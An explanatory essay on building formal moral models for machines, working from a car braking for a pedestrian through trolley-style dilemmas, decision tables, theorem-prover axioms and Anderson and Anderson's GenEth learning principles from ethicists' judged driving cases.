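# Building a machine's moral model from simple traffic cases up to real-life decisions

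## Machine ethics and the pedestrian case

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. It differs from computer ethics, which concerns how people use computers. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in a magazine article in 1987, and researchers held a first symposium under that name in 2005. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) places the field between AI, philosophy and cognitive science and gives it three questions: why anyone should want moral machines, whether a machine can really be moral, and how engineers would build one. Formal moral models belong to the third question. A formal moral model precisely describes a choice, its morally relevant features, and a rule for choosing based on those features, in a form that a computer can apply.

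### Safe machines and machines that reason about right and wrong

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argue that existing product safety practices are enough for a toaster that might catch fire, but not for machines that operate away from their designers. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex system, and often none of them can predict how it will act in a new situation. Allen and his colleagues therefore argue that, to minimise harm, such a system has to consider the harm each of its options might do and choose accordingly.

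The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agents, and much of the later literature uses his distinction. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he describes ethical impact agents as machines whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Even a digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, usually as safety features, such as a cockpit alarm that warns of another plane on a collision path or a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can process moral information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the main example. Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents because he considers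 implicit agency insufficient and full agency too ambitious for now.

A machine that stops for pedestrians can be either an implicit or an explicit ethical agent. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield counts a robot that detects a person in front of it and halts as an implicit agent. His own laboratory robot simulates the consequences of each of its next possible actions and picks among them by hard-coded rules for minimising harm. He argues that this makes it an explicit agent, though he also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it has no choice about following the rules and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. An onlooker who saw both robots stop could not tell them apart. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be "only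 a matter of degree". For a builder, the useful test is probably whether the machine contains a description that somebody could inspect and correct, setting out its alternatives and what counts for and against each.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, whose 2019 critique Stenseke sets out at length, think that safe machines are enough. A heart monitor, for instance, does not need to reflect on right and wrong; it should report to the doctors, who make the moral decisions. They seem to be right about a car with a clear road and working brakes. Their argument is weaker where every option causes harm. If the car cannot stop in time and there is a cyclist in the next lane, an instruction to be safe does not rank staying in lane against swerving, and whatever the software does amounts to a ranking. One can reply that a careful enough car would rarely get into that position, but it could still happen.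 Stenseke accepts much of the critique and still defends the project, partly by arguing that nobody can judge whether moral machines are desirable without a clearer idea of what kinds engineers can build.

### Brake or continue

A car is moving at speed towards a person standing in the road. The model has two *options*, to brake or to continue. Each option leads to a state of affairs, called its *outcome*. If the car brakes, the person is unhurt and the passenger arrives a few seconds late. If it continues, it hits the person and the passenger arrives on time. If these outcomes are certain, the decision is a *minimal scenario*, meaning one with very few options and known outcomes.

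A *moral feature* is a property of an option that counts for or against it morally. Harm to a person is a moral feature, and the passenger's delay is arguably a slight one, but the colour of the car is not. A *principle* is the rule the model uses to get from moral features to a *verdict*, which marks options as permitted, forbidden or preferred. For example, a principle might forbid any option that harms a person if some other option harms nobody. In the pedestrian case, the verdict permits braking and forbids continuing. A *judged case* is a scenario together with the verdict that people, often ethicists, have given on it.

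Nobody disputes the right verdict in the pedestrian case, so it is a good place to start: if a model gets it wrong, the fault lies in the model. But the case does little to show which principle is right. "Minimise total harm" yields the right verdict, and so does "always brake", which would be dangerous on a motorway. Choosing between principles takes more cases, and the number of possible cases grows quickly as features are added. If each option either has or lacks a given feature, two options and one feature make four possible scenarios, while ten features make 4¹⁰, a little over a million. No panel of ethicists will judge that many, so the model has to use a principle to generalise from the judged cases to the rest.

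A machine's moral model can extend from simple traffic cases to real-life decisions only if its language marks the differences that matter. *Expressiveness* is the range of morally different situations that a model's language can tell apart, and the trolley problem shows what happens when a model has too little of it. Philippa Foot introduced the case in 1967, in an essay on abortion. In her version, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track where five men are working onto a track where one man is. Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976, and philosophers have since devised many variants, including one in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a bystander off a bridge into its path.

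Most people accept steering towards the one worker and reject pushing the bystander. Now suppose that a model records a single feature, the number of deaths. It describes both cases as five deaths against one. Because the descriptions are identical, every principle written in that language returns the same verdict for both, and no adjustment of weights will change that. The builder has to add a feature, such as whether the death is the means of saving the five. (Whether cases so far from ordinary driving deserve this attention is a separate dispute.)

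### The moral theories behind the principles

Builders seldom invent principles from nothing. They borrow them from moral philosophy, and four bodies of theory supply most of what formal models use.

Consequentialists hold that the right option is the one with the best consequences. In the classical version, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, one multiplies the intensity of each affected person's pleasure or pain by its duration, and by its probability if the outcome is uncertain, then adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If the passenger's delay counts as −1 and the pedestrian's injury as −1,000, the car should brake. This arithmetic is simple to program. The standard objection is that, with the same numbers, a train carrying 1,001 passengers should run the person over rather than delay each of them by the same few seconds. Critics add that a sum of future consequences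 leaves out rights and what people deserve for their past actions.

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to more good. Under Immanuel Kant's best-known test, an agent should act only on a rule that it could will everyone to follow. In a formal model, a duty of this kind usually becomes a hard constraint that rules out any option that harms a person, however many passengers are in a hurry. This settles the train case, but when every option harms someone, the constraint rules them all out and the model has nothing left to choose.

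In 1930, W. D. Ross listed seven *prima facie* duties, meaning duties that bind unless a stronger one outweighs them in the case at hand. A car taking a patient to hospital has some duty to get there quickly and a much stronger one not to injure anybody on the way, so it brakes. Allen and colleagues compare absolute duties to hard constraints, which a system may never violate, and prima facie duties to soft constraints, which it may relax in pursuit of other goals. Ross's theory fits ordinary moral thinking better than a single absolute rule does, but it lacks a procedure for deciding which duty is stronger when two conflict, so the machine's builder has to supply one.

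The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, treats harm that is a side effect of an action differently from harm that is the means to an end. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, write the doctrine as conditions that a program can check, using numbers for how good or bad each action and consequence is. The action must not be bad. The agent must intend some good consequence and no bad one. No bad consequence may be the causal means to a good one, and the total value of the consequences must be positive. Steering the trolley towards the one worker meets these conditions because his death does not help save the five, but pushing the bystander violates the condition on means because his body stops the trolley.

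In the pedestrian case, the conditions about intention and means do not forbid driving on, because the driver's aim is to be punctual and hitting the person does not help achieve it. Only the last condition, the overall balance, forbids it. All four theories can therefore reach the same verdict on this minimal scenario for different reasons, so a builder who uses only this scenario has no evidence about which theory's reasoning the model should follow.

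### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid construction

Dennis and Fisher describe three ways of giving a machine a moral principle. Top-down builders take a theory from philosophy and program the machine to apply it. Bottom-up builders have the machine learn from data. Hybrid builders have the machine learn some of what a theory needs, such as the values of outcomes, and then apply the theory top-down. For the car, a top-down builder writes a rule that harm to a person outranks delay. A bottom-up builder collects many scenarios with people's verdicts and fits a model to them. A hybrid builder might fix the features and the form of the rule by hand and have the machine learn each feature's weight.

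Most of the field's early work was top-down, according to the systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), with a few hybrids such as GenEth, which learned explicit rules from ethicists' input. The review found a steady rise from 2020 in reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to rewards, but no explicit intention in that work to train agents in any particular moral theory. The division into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches has carried over to language models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives Delphi, a model that learned from 1.7 million annotations of everyday moral judgement, as its bottom-up example.

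Explicit rules and learned models tend to have opposite strengths. Explicit rules can be inspected, and there are established techniques for proving things about them. Yet Allen and colleagues complain that philosophers' principles often yield incompatible recommendations or none at all. An action's consequences also continue without limit, so calculating them all may be beyond any computer. Learned models can cover situations that no one wrote a rule for, but they may contain no readable rules, and assurance about them is only probabilistic. Allen and colleagues also doubt the idea of raising a machine like a child, since that process is so unreliable at producing moral people. Hybrids of the two methods look attractive because, as Dennis and Fisher point out, the established proof techniques apply again if the learned part ends up as explicit rules.

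### Two ways for a model to be wrong

*Verification* checks that a model does what its specification says, while *validation* checks that the specified behaviour is morally acceptable in the situations where the model will be used. Dennis and Fisher describe a model from their own work that passed verification but failed validation.

The researchers had programmed the double-effect conditions into a smart home and tested it with a fire at night. The house could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The model valued the occupants' safety at +10 and the lights being on at −1, to represent the electricity they use. The researchers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate, for a total of +9, but it would not. The doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one, and the model counted the lights being on as a bad consequence, although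 people needed them to see and leave safely. (The printed model also breaks the condition on intention, since it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence.) The program had applied the doctrine correctly, and the error was in assigning the −1 to the lights being on. The team could not at first agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards assigning the −1 to electricity consumption, as a further effect of the lights that plays no part in the rescue.

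They were arguing against the view that a system is correct by construction once the people it affects have approved its values. Many sensible people would have approved the values in this one. One misplaced number can cause the same mistake in the pedestrian case, even though the car has only two options. Suppose that a modeller, wanting to record the passenger's delay, assigns a small negative value to the car's slowing down. Because slowing down is how the pedestrian survives, a bad consequence is now the means to a good one, and the model forbids braking. If the modeller assigns the negative value to the late arrival instead, the model permits braking again.

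Validation is the harder check because many dilemmas have no agreed answer to compare the machine's verdict with. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) found no accepted method for validating these systems.

### Growing the model

A builder can start with a choice between braking and continuing, then enlarge the model one piece at a time by adding another moral feature, a chance that the brakes fail, a third manoeuvre, an intention, or a sequence of actions. After each addition, the builder reruns all the earlier judged cases, along with new ones that the addition should handle. Dennis and Fisher suggest something similar for machines that learn their users' values while in use, which could recheck themselves against standard scenarios and flag any preference that conflicts with ordinary ethics. Nallur's proposal of separate ethics for separate domains, as a step towards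 general moral competence, also suits this approach, because a moral model of driving is more manageable than one that covers everything.

Whether a small model can grow in this way without being rebuilt depends on what the builder adds. Adding a new moral feature may leave the old verdicts unchanged, because the old scenarios lack that feature. But adding risk can make a rule such as "forbid any option that harms a person if some other option harms nobody" stop giving guidance. The rule works when outcomes are certain, but in driving every option carries some chance of injury, so no option is sure to harm nobody. The builder then has to replace the rule and recheck the old verdicts.

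The other uncertainty is whether success on small cases predicts success on real ones. Allen and colleagues use "bounded morality" to describe a machine that behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers foresaw. Moor shows how such a boundary can stay hidden by imagining a program, the "Goodman agent", that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of the year. It works correctly until 2000, then treats new dates as older than those of the 1990s. No number of tests on twentieth-century dates would have revealed the fault. A moral model might likewise succeed only because of something that all tidy pedestrian scenarios share, such as a person in plain view or an outcome stated in advance. Moor expects robots to decide well in some situations and badly in others, and he would establish their competence one area of decision-making at a time.

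## Choosing a first scenario and writing it as a formal model

Ideally, people would agree on the verdict in a first scenario, and a short description would capture everything that matters about it. Different principles would lead to different verdicts, which would help the builder choose between them. The scenario would also resemble decisions the machine will face. No traffic case has all of these properties, so the builder must decide which to do without at the start.

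### Three candidate cases

Braking for a pedestrian does well on agreement and simplicity, but its simple description leaves out the problem of recognizing the pedestrian, and a failure to do so has killed someone. In 2018 a self-driving vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in the street. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) recounts that the software apparently kept switching between labeling her "vehicle", "person" and "other object", and that it made no allowance for jaywalkers. A moral model that takes "there is a person ahead" as its input would have returned the right verdict, but the car's other software never consistently classified her as a person.

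Easy first cases exist outside traffic too. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) designed a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. Its decision tree checks whether something is in the robot's path, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. The robot stops for a ladybird because, unlike a cat, it is small enough to be sucked up. Notes at the branches give the moral, economic or operational reason for each step. Bendel calls the moral assumptions crude and does not need everyone to share them, because a customer who wants spiders gone can buy a different device. A carmaker cannot rely on customer choice in this way, because the car also affects pedestrians, who did not choose it.

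In a forced dilemma, every option does serious harm. Suppose a car's brakes have failed, two people are in the road ahead and one person is standing to the side. Going straight kills the two and swerving kills the one. *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 2.1* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) presents a brake-failure case like this to AI students. Principles that agree about the pedestrian can disagree here. *What Moral Decisions Should Driverless Cars Make* (Rahwan, 2020) contrasts a "Bentham" car, which minimises total harm even if that means killing a bystander or its own passenger, with a "Kant" car, which takes no action that explicitly harms a human being and stays on course even if more people get hurt. There is no agreed verdict on the dilemma, though, so a builder whose model swerves cannot tell from this case whether the model is wrong.

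The third candidate is ordinary driving, such as deciding how much room to leave when overtaking a cyclist. A driver who crosses the centre line lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the risk to oncoming traffic. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) calls this an ethical decision because it transfers risk from one person to another, and he thinks drivers often make such decisions without noticing. The law does not settle all of them. Goodall gives an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a branch blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is empty. A reasonable person crosses the double yellow line to drive round the branch, but a car that strictly obeys the law waits until somebody clears the road.

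The cyclist case can teach a model how much one consideration should give way to another, and the car will face it every day. But it is a hard case to start with. The car has to choose from a range of distances, people agree only roughly on which is best, and every distance leaves some chance of a collision, so the model would need a way to handle risk before it could represent the case.

### Whether forced dilemmas mislead

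Self-driving cars are unlikely to avoid every forced dilemma, though some engineers dismiss such dilemmas as imaginary. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, a former director at the robotaxi company Waymo, says that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers do not. He says that a self-driving car must never get into such a situation, and that its designers build it never to react too late. This is a sensible design goal, but Goodall reports that on roads a car can only reduce the probability of entering what roboticists call an "inevitable collision state", a position from which every possible movement ends in a crash. A passenger car at 100 km/h takes three seconds to stop, and nobody can reliably predict the surrounding traffic for that long. Even if every vehicle drove perfectly, there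 would still be pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Goodall cites 256,000 crashes with wildlife in the United States in 2000.

Human drivers do face something like the dilemma. BBC Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* describes a bus driver who swerved to avoid two cyclists on a sharp corner of a South African mountain pass in March 2015. The bus overturned, killing three passengers. Police then talked about prosecuting the driver for culpable homicide.

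Still, an unavoidable crash is a dilemma only if the car keeps enough control to choose what it hits and its sensors detect the options, so true dilemmas are rarer than unavoidable crashes. Neither Twohig nor Goodall estimates how often dilemmas would occur. LaCroix objects to most uses of these cases in machine ethics but accepts that the car will need some response to them, however rare they are.

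A more serious complaint than rarity is that the dilemma has the wrong structure. Goodall points out that the trolley problem is fairly simple next to real driving, because it contains one decision and states the consequence of each alternative. Roff (2018) builds her whole case on this in *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution. A car makes a long sequence of decisions from incomplete sensor readings, and each action only shifts the probabilities of what happens next. If the car learns by trial and reward, its engineers would have to put it through hundreds or perhaps thousands of simulated trolley cases. They would first have to specify which answer earns the reward, a choice they cannot derive from the mathematics. Roff also argues that either major moral theory resolves the puzzle before any engineering begins, because a builder who counts lives saves the larger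 number, and one who holds that killing is always impermissible disregards the numbers.

This last argument seems to prove less than Roff wants. It shows that the dilemma is easy once the builder has a theory, but a builder at this stage does not have one. The dilemma is useful because the theories give different answers to it.

Roff also thinks that the attention paid to trolley cases draws people away from duller choices with larger effects, such as how a system should trade one objective against another or what level of safety is acceptable. According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the trolley problem influenced the German Ethics Commission report that paved the way for Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving. LaCroix makes a narrower criticism, of researchers who use dilemmas as benchmarks, meaning a dataset plus a score. In the best-known dataset, from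 the Moral Machine survey, the "right" answer is whatever most respondents preferred, so a high score measures agreement with the public rather than moral quality. Wright, in an abstract for the University of Liverpool's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Series*, calls such survey results largely irrelevant to what the car should do and says builders should start from duties of justice, which the state could in principle legitimately enforce.

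The usual defence of dilemmas compares them to controlled experiments. Lin, whom Roff quotes at length, says that a dilemma isolates and tests a couple of assumptions about whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. A chemist who wants to know what one reagent does holds the rest of the mixture constant, and it is no criticism that these conditions are artificial. Lin adds that programmers, unlike a startled driver, have time to think about the answer in advance and so bear more responsibility for getting it wrong.

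The defence assumes that a consideration counts for as much outside the experiment as inside it, which ethicists, unlike chemists, mostly cannot check. Quartz's *The push to create AI-friendly ethics codes is stripping all nuance* reports some evidence against this assumption from two studies in which researchers varied the agent, the action and the consequences in short stories. Among 525 people judging low-stakes stories, the action itself, such as telling a lie, had the most influence on the verdict. Among 786 people judging stories in which somebody could die, the consequences had the most. The studies used different groups and different stories, so the comparison is rough. But if it holds, a model that took its weights from lethal dilemmas would give too much weight to outcomes and too little to conduct in everyday situations.

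The objections are strong against using a dilemma to set weights or to grade a finished system, but much weaker against using one to find out which features a model needs and where two candidate principles disagree. LaCroix allows that dilemmas have appropriate uses in machine ethics. A builder can design from a dilemma without scoring a system by it, so starting from one need not repeat the mistake of benchmarking. LaCroix treats the two as part of the same mistake, and quotes Bonnemains and colleagues, who think it legitimate to take classic dilemmas as "a starting point" for automated judgement. In a talk published by the University of Oxford (2022), Edmond Awad, one of the survey's creators, concedes that driverless cars may face such dilemmas very rarely or never, but says they will face less stylised trade-offs of a kind that people already resolve daily.

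A reasonable order is therefore to start with the pedestrian case, to check that the model works at all, then add the brake failure case to distinguish between the principles, and leave the cyclist case until the model can represent risk.

### The first decision table

Conitzer observes in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* that moral reasoning lacks a broadly accepted mathematical framework like those for logic, uncertainty and strategic decisions, so there is no standard notation to copy. The simplest adequate model is probably a table in which each row is an option and the columns give its outcome and moral features. Applying the principle to the rows for one scenario gives a verdict.

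Let *d* be the number of deaths that an option leads to, and let *r* be 1 if the option redirects harm onto a bystander and 0 if it does not. Here are two principles a builder might try:

- *Fewest deaths*: choose the option with the lowest *d*.
- *No redirection*: strike out every option with *r* = 1, then choose the one with the lowest *d* among those left.

Assume that a collision at this speed is always fatal.

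| Scenario | Option | Outcome | *d* | *r* | Fewest deaths | No redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | Brake | Nobody dies, passenger is late | 0 | 0 | chosen | chosen |
| Pedestrian ahead | Continue | Pedestrian dies | 1 | 0 | rejected | rejected |
| Brakes failed | Go straight | Two people ahead die | 2 | 0 | rejected | chosen |
| Brakes failed | Swerve | One person at the side dies | 1 | 1 | chosen | rejected |

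In the pedestrian case, the two principles agree whatever the numbers are. Neither option redirects harm, so the second principle rules out nothing and reduces to the first. The same is true of every scenario where *r* is 0 for all options. A builder could collect a thousand variants of the pedestrian case, at night, in rain, with a child or an adult in the road, and the two principles would agree on all of them.

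Any other principle that forbids needless harm (harm that another option would avoid entirely) also rules out "continue". In the brake-failure case, both options harm somebody, so the ban rules out neither, and the choice depends on the rest of the principle.

The columns matter as much as the principle. Without *r*, the builder could not write down the no-redirection rule, and the model would swerve by default. If the builder had replaced *d* with a yes or no for "harms a person", whiplash and death would both count as "yes", and the model could not choose between the options even in the easy case. Goodall notes that a car under Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm humans, might not brake because braking would give its occupants whiplash. Like other hard constraints, the no-redirection rule also gives no answer when every option breaks it.

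A principle can also rank its concerns by seriousness. A lecture for AI4Industry (2023) describes an aircraft on the ground with three options. Turning left damages the aircraft and airport hardware, turning right damages the aircraft and risks hitting people, and continuing risks a collision with a manned aircraft. The program selects the left turn by comparing plans two at a time. It ignores the concerns that both plans violate, then compares the most serious remaining violation in each. The plan with the more serious violation is worse, and if they are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse.

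This works for the aircraft but gives an odd result for the brake failure. If the builder records "killing" as one concern however many people die, both options violate it, so it can't distinguish between them. The only remaining difference is the redirection, so the car goes straight, even with 200 people ahead. The builder can avoid this by recording each death as a separate violation, and must then specify in the ranking how a second death compares with a redirection.

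### The same case as logical axioms

Instead of using a table, a builder can write the case as axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. A program called a theorem prover can then search for a proof of a given statement from those axioms. *Computational Morality*, by Sutcliffe, Sharma and Lieberman, applies a prover called Vampire to self-driving car dilemmas.

*The Deathly Dilemma*, from the online theorem-proving library TPTP, describes their method as a loop. A person first works through some scenarios, making a choice in each and writing down the reason. The person then encodes the scenario, axioms for calculating who dies, and the reasons, which become morality axioms. The next steps are to conjecture what the car should do, run Vampire and "be surprised". The person then adjusts the morality axioms and repeats the loop. TPTP's *The Encoding* lists the scenario axioms, background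 axioms and morality axioms separately. Like the separation between the rows of a table and the principle, this lets a builder change the morality without changing the facts.

In simplified form, the brake failure and the fewest-deaths principle come to four lines, where the arrow means "implies":

```
deaths(straight) = 2
deaths(swerve) = 1
deaths(swerve) < deaths(straight)  →  take_decision(swerve)
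deaths(straight) < deaths(swerve)  →  take_decision(straight)
```

The builder asks whether `take_decision(swerve)` follows. It does, by the third line, because 1 is less than 2. TPTP's *Background Axioms* includes a rule that the car takes only one decision, so a prover can also prove that the car does not go straight.

If there are two people at the side as well, neither inequality holds, so neither decision follows. The published file contains a rule that the car must do one or the other, but it is switched off. Switching it on would not help much, because the prover could then show that the car goes straight or swerves, but not which. A builder might try to fix the tie by changing "less than" to "at most", but then both decisions follow, which contradicts the rule allowing only one. Adding a ban on redirecting harm alongside the fewest-deaths rule also creates a contradiction, because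 in the brake failure one axiom requires swerving and the other forbids it. A table would only have shown two columns that disagree, but in ordinary logic a contradiction makes the model useless, because every statement follows from it.

The published background axioms contain two such traps, neither of which involves moral disagreement. The file counts 20 kinds of victim, from doctors and athletes to cats. It counts girls as both women and children, then adds those two counts to get the total for "women and children", so each girl is counted twice and each boy once. If a builder wrote a morality axiom to save women and children first, the model would favour girls over boys, and the builder might well look for the error in the morality axiom.

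The other trap is worse because it can make the axioms contradictory. The file defines the number of men killed as the sum of seven entries, one of which is for boys. The sum is 1 whether the victim is one ordinary man or one boy, and logic allows equal terms to replace each other. But the axiom for children's deaths has to pick out the boys' entry from inside that sum. Given a scenario in which one ordinary man dies, a prover can replace his sum with the sum for one boy, and so derive both that no child dies and that one child dies. Once somebody adds such a scenario to the axioms as printed, a prover could in principle justify any decision. Vampire may well find the intended proof first, without using the contradiction. A simple precaution is to run the prover to check for a contradiction before using it to work out what the car should do.

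These errors are a reason to write the model down, since nobody could have found them in a set of intuitions. They also show how little an encoding in logic guarantees. TPTP's *The Lessons* says that morals are hard to know, formalise, encode and predict. Double-counting the girls was an encoding problem. The language was also limited. The exercise had not yet used modal logic, which adds words such as "necessarily" and "possibly", though the team planned to include statements like "it is necessary to swerve". *Taking Principles Seriously* gives quantified modal logic as a language for formalising principles such as double effect and the categorical imperative.

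### Weights chosen by feel

The Miami team also sketched a "math model" that doesn't use proofs. A person rates each attribute of the potential victims, such as age or health, as important, somewhat important or not important, and ranks the possible values of each attribute from "really want to save" down to "willing to kill". A formula turns the ratings into a score for each group, and the model predicts the person will save the group with the highest score. The team planned to test the predictions with a survey.

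Sweeney's "ethics calculator" is a more ambitious design of the same type, intended for a future general AI. It describes each option as a list of "value destructions", such as pain or a violated right, and "value builds", their positive counterparts. Arson, for example, involves destroyed property, a violation of property rights, and possibly injury or death. The calculator weights the entries, adds them up and selects the option with the greatest expected long-term value. Sweeney wants rights to have large weights, so that an AI does not violate them on a huge scale for the greater good.

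Building the model revealed a double-counting problem. If a model gives a rescue +100 for the life saved and also gives doing nothing −100 for the life lost, the two options differ by 200 for a single life. A competing consideration worth between 100 and 200 then loses when it should win. Sweeney first avoided this by fixing "do nothing" at zero, and later by rewriting the lists so that no entry was the opposite of another.

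The weights have a weaker basis. Sweeney chose them by "feel", to match personal intuitions, and reports no wildly counterintuitive results in an admittedly very small number of scenarios. The brake failure case shows why that is weak support. If each death counts −100 and redirecting harm counts −150, then with two people ahead, going straight scores −200 and swerving scores −250. The car goes straight, and a builder who thinks redirection is wrong will be satisfied. But with three people ahead, going straight scores −300 and the car swerves. Any penalty greater than 100 would have given the same verdict in the original case, but a penalty of 350 would have kept the car on course until there were five people ahead. A builder who picks a number that feels right for two people has also decided the case of three, probably without thinking about it.

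Sweeney expects that moving the weights outside limited ranges would make the results obviously wrong. That may be so, but finding those ranges requires test cases judged by someone other than the person who chose the weights. Goodall describes a model that works this way, the "Metric of Evil", which came from research funded by the US Army. It too adds up the badness of each consequence, adjusting for uncertainty and intention. A panel of experts rated a set of test cases, and the developers adjusted the weights until the model's output matched the ratings. Goodall objects that the model identifies the more ethical of two actions but provides no evidence for the conclusion.

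## Adding moral considerations one judged case at a time

The developers of the Metric of Evil used a panel's ratings to set weights. GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, uses ethicists' verdicts to determine also which features the model has. It starts with no moral features and a principle that treats all actions as equal (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). Ethicists enter judged cases one at a time, and after each one the program searches for a principle that fits every verdict so far.

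### How GenEth represents a case and learns from it

A feature is a whole number that records how far an action has some property, with negative numbers for its absence. Each feature comes with a duty either to minimise it, as with harm, or to maximise it, as with respect for a driver's autonomy. The model represents each action only as a list of numbers, or *tuple*, showing how far the action satisfies or violates each duty.

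A judged case compares two actions. For each duty, GenEth subtracts the worse action's number from the better one's. If the better action satisfies a duty (+1) and the worse one violates it (−1), the difference is 2. Swapping the two actions reverses the sign of every difference and produces a *negative case*, a comparison that the principle must reject.

The principle is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum difference for every duty. If Δdᵢ is the difference between actions a₁ and a₂ on duty *i*, and vᵢ is a clause's minimum for that duty, then:

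p(a₁, a₂) is true if, in at least one clause, Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every duty *i*.

To get a verdict, one tests braking against continuing and continuing against braking. If only braking passes, the principle ranks braking higher. If both pass, it ranks them equally, as the starting principle does with every pair. If neither passes, it does not rank them.

GenEth finds the clauses by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that takes positive and negative examples and produces logical rules covering all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. It starts with one clause whose minimums are all as low as possible, so that every comparison passes. It then raises the minimums until no negative case passes. If this also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds a new clause, again with the lowest minimums, and raises those until the clause covers at least one of the excluded positive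 cases and no negative ones. It repeats this until every positive case is covered.

The program is designed to keep the minimums low, because a principle that fitted the judged cases exactly would not cover any others. In *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program, Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a single duty that one action satisfies and the other violates, a difference of 2. The rule "Δd = 2" fits this case, but it doesn't cover one where the first action satisfies the duty and the second neither satisfies nor violates it, a difference of 1. Raising the minimum one step from −2 instead gives "Δd ≥ −1", which covers that case correctly but also accepts a difference of 0, where neither action is better. Anderson and Anderson therefore call all verdicts on unjudged cases provisional. Entering comparisons with a difference of 0 as negative cases raises the minimum to 1.

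### Contradictions and missing features

The same paper shows how conflicting verdicts expand the language. A system reminds a patient to take medication, the patient refuses, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. In the first case, the patient will be harmed without the medication, and the right verdict is to notify. From this case, GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm.

In the next case, the medication would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify. The ethicist enters "benefit" as the feature. Because the better action lacks this feature, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit, which the ethicist rejects. But under a duty to maximise benefit, nothing favours the better action. A finer scale would not help, so GenEth prompts for another feature, and the ethicist adds respect for the patient's autonomy.

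The next case involves a medication that would make debilitating symptoms vanish. The system should notify the overseer in this case but not in the case of slight discomfort, even though both have the same values for benefit and autonomy. As with the two trolley cases, no principle can distinguish them. GenEth reports the contradiction, and the ethicist has to change a verdict, add a feature or use a finer scale. The ethicist widens the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2 to separate large benefits from small ones. Another contradiction arises when a patient offered a small benefit does not respond at all. The system should notify the overseer, so the ethicist adds a feature for interaction with the patient.

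Adding features as judged cases require them is a practical answer to the problem of expressiveness. A builder does not have to foresee every feature, because a contradiction shows that one is missing or too coarse. But GenEth only detects the gap, and the ethicist has to choose the feature that fills it. The ethicist already knows which verdict the feature must produce, and a narrow enough feature can reconcile any two verdicts. With enough of these, the principle would fit every judged case but give the builder little guidance on new ones.

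Cases can also conflict even when their descriptions differ. Suppose ethicists want the overseer told about a confused patient who refuses a medication of no benefit. Notifying has less in its favour here than in the case of slight discomfort, where the verdict was not to notify. Because clauses contain only minimums, any clause that accepts notification for the confused patient also accepts it for the uncomfortable one. No principle of this form fits both verdicts, so the conflict still reveals that a feature, confusion, is missing. But if the confused patient's medication had brought a large benefit, a principle based on that benefit could have fit the verdict, and nobody would have looked for a missing feature.

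### Six driving cases

In the 2014 paper's driving example, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car's automated control can take over or leave the driver in control. The differences below are in the order collision, lane, driver's autonomy, speed and harm to persons. All five duties are to maximise something good, such as preventing collisions or harm.

| Case | Situation | Verdict | Difference |
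|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lane change | Object ahead, driver moves into a clear lane | Leave driver in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Weaving | Driver goes in and out of the lane, nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. Hospital | Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. Hay bale | Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
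| 5. Speeding | Driver far exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Pedestrian | Person ahead, driver can't change lanes and is not braking | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

The lane change brings in three features: collision, lane and autonomy. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1), so the two differ only on autonomy. Each feature runs from −1 to 1, so differences run from −2 to 2, and the search begins with minimums of (−2, −2, −2). Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the negative case, (0, 0, −2). The principle is now "Δautonomy ≥ −1". Under it, an action that fully respects the driver's autonomy is preferable to one that violates it.

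That is wrong for the weaving driver, so GenEth has to revise its principle to match the ethicists' verdict. The features stay the same, but the principle now needs two clauses. One still protects autonomy, as long as the action is not much worse at staying in lane. The other allows any action that is better at staying in lane.

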